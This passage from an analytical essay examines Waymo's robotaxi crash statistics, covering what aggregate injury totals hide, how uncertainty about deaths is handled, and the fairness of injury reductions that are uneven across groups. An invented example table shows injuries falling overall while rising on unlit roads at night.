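These figures come from Waymo's rounded speeds and an assumed delay, not from measurements of the crash. Still, they suggest that driving 4 mph slower would have more than made up for a person's slower reaction, and that driving 1 mph slower might have been enough for the robotaxi.

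It is less clear how many careful drivers would have slowed to 13 mph. The robotaxi was already 8 mph below the limit, and many people would have passed the queue faster. Investigators could find out by recording drivers' speeds there on ordinary school mornings. If attentive drivers typically pass at 12 mph, Waymo's comparison leaves out the most important decision, which was how fast to pass the queue. If they pass at 20 mph, the robotaxi was more cautious than they are, though it could still have been going too fast.

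### What the totals leave out

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. Those incidents injured nobody, so they would not have appeared in the injury figures even if the comparison had included freeways. The injury figures would also omit incidents in which the cars illegally passed school buses without hitting a child. A good record on city streets is also weak evidence of how safely the cars will drive on a new type of road with higher speeds and different hazards.

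The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo is right that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison, but this means a bad update could be hard to spot. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At its average rate, the fleet would have about one pedestrian injury crash in that distance. An update that tripled the rate would produce about four, which a company could mistake for bad luck.

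Cars with the same software can also repeat a mistake many times in a day, as five did at ramp closures in Phoenix. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent. If one fault can cause several crashes before the company reacts, those intervals understate the uncertainty about future crashes.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because its fleet has not driven far enough. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. Over the distance Waymo has driven, they would have 2.7 fatal crashes on average, and a fleet that was no safer would have a 7 per cent chance of having none. Even a record with no fatal crashes would therefore fall just short of the usual 95 per cent standard for showing that the fleet is safer. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but pedestrian deaths are concentrated on fast roads and in the dark,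 and Waymo's summary has no separate figures for either.

### Fewer injuries overall, but more for some

Suppose robotaxis replace all human drivers in a city, with these invented results:

| Pedestrians injured per year | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| At crosswalks | 600 | 60 |
| Midblock, by day or on lit roads | 350 | 70 |
| Midblock, on unlit roads at night | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 |

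Total injuries fall by 78 per cent, but injuries on unlit roads at night rise by 80 per cent. Someone who cares only about the total would accept this, because 780 fewer people are hurt. Waymo makes a related argument, citing a RAND Corporation study which found that deploying automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

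Another test is whether each person could accept the change before knowing who will be hurt. Most people could, because they also cross at crosswalks and in daylight. In this example, a person's overall risk falls if unlit crossings at night make up less than about 52 per cent of their present risk. But someone who walks home from a night shift along an unlit road may be above that level. They could reasonably object to facing more danger so that others are safer, especially if they never use a robotaxi.

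People who give priority to those already at a disadvantage take that objection even more seriously, because a neighbourhood without street lights or sidewalks may already have more dangerous roads than richer areas. Others reply that the 780 people spared an injury have an equally strong claim, and that it would be strange to ignore them just because nobody can name them.

In this example, the city can protect the last group without causing more injuries in the others. If it keeps robotaxis off unlit roads at night and people drive there instead, injuries in the last group return to 50 and the total falls to 180. Whenever a company can identify the roads where its cars do worse than people, restricting the cars there protects the group at risk and reduces total injuries, so a good average does not justify leaving the cars on those roads.

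The choice is harder when a company can't protect the people at risk by keeping its cars off certain roads, for instance if the software often misses people in reflective clothing. Stopping the whole fleet would protect them, but many injuries that the cars now prevent would happen again. The company can defensibly keep the cars running while engineers fix the fault, provided it discloses the fault and slows the cars where it can. But outsiders can't tell whether a company faces this choice if it publishes only a crash total.

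### The figures that would decide it for midblock pedestrians

Waymo's downloadable crash list includes locations, so a researcher could try to sort the seven pedestrian crashes into midblock and crosswalk cases. To make the comparison, the researcher would also need the 93 expected crashes sorted the same way, and by lighting conditions. Police reports often record where the pedestrian was, so Waymo could probably estimate that breakdown for at least some of its cities.

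Sorting the crashes by type would not be enough without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven cars. This method can include companies that publish no mileage, but it cannot show whether any type of crash has become more or less common per mile. In the example above, pedestrians on unlit roads rise from 5 to 41 per cent of the injured. If their injuries had fallen from 50 to 40 instead, their share would still have risen, to 24 per cent.

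Seven crashes are also too few to break down by light, road type and software version. Waymo would need to publish how many times its cars respond too late per million encounters with people in the road, whether or not anyone is hurt. The figures should cover midblock and crosswalk encounters at similar speeds, by day and at night, and include people the software missed at first but found when engineers reprocessed the recordings.

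Waymo's sensors also record how nearby human drivers respond to pedestrians, which could supply a comparison on the same streets. The results for midblock crossings at night would then have fairly clear implications:

| Late responses by the robotaxi, midblock at night | What would follow |
|---|---|
| More frequent than for human drivers | Restrict or slow the cars on those roads until the software improves |
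| Less frequent than for human drivers, but well above the robotaxi's own crosswalk rate | The cars are an improvement, but have a weakness that engineers should investigate |
| Less frequent than for human drivers, and close to the crosswalk rate | The concern is largely answered for these pedestrians |
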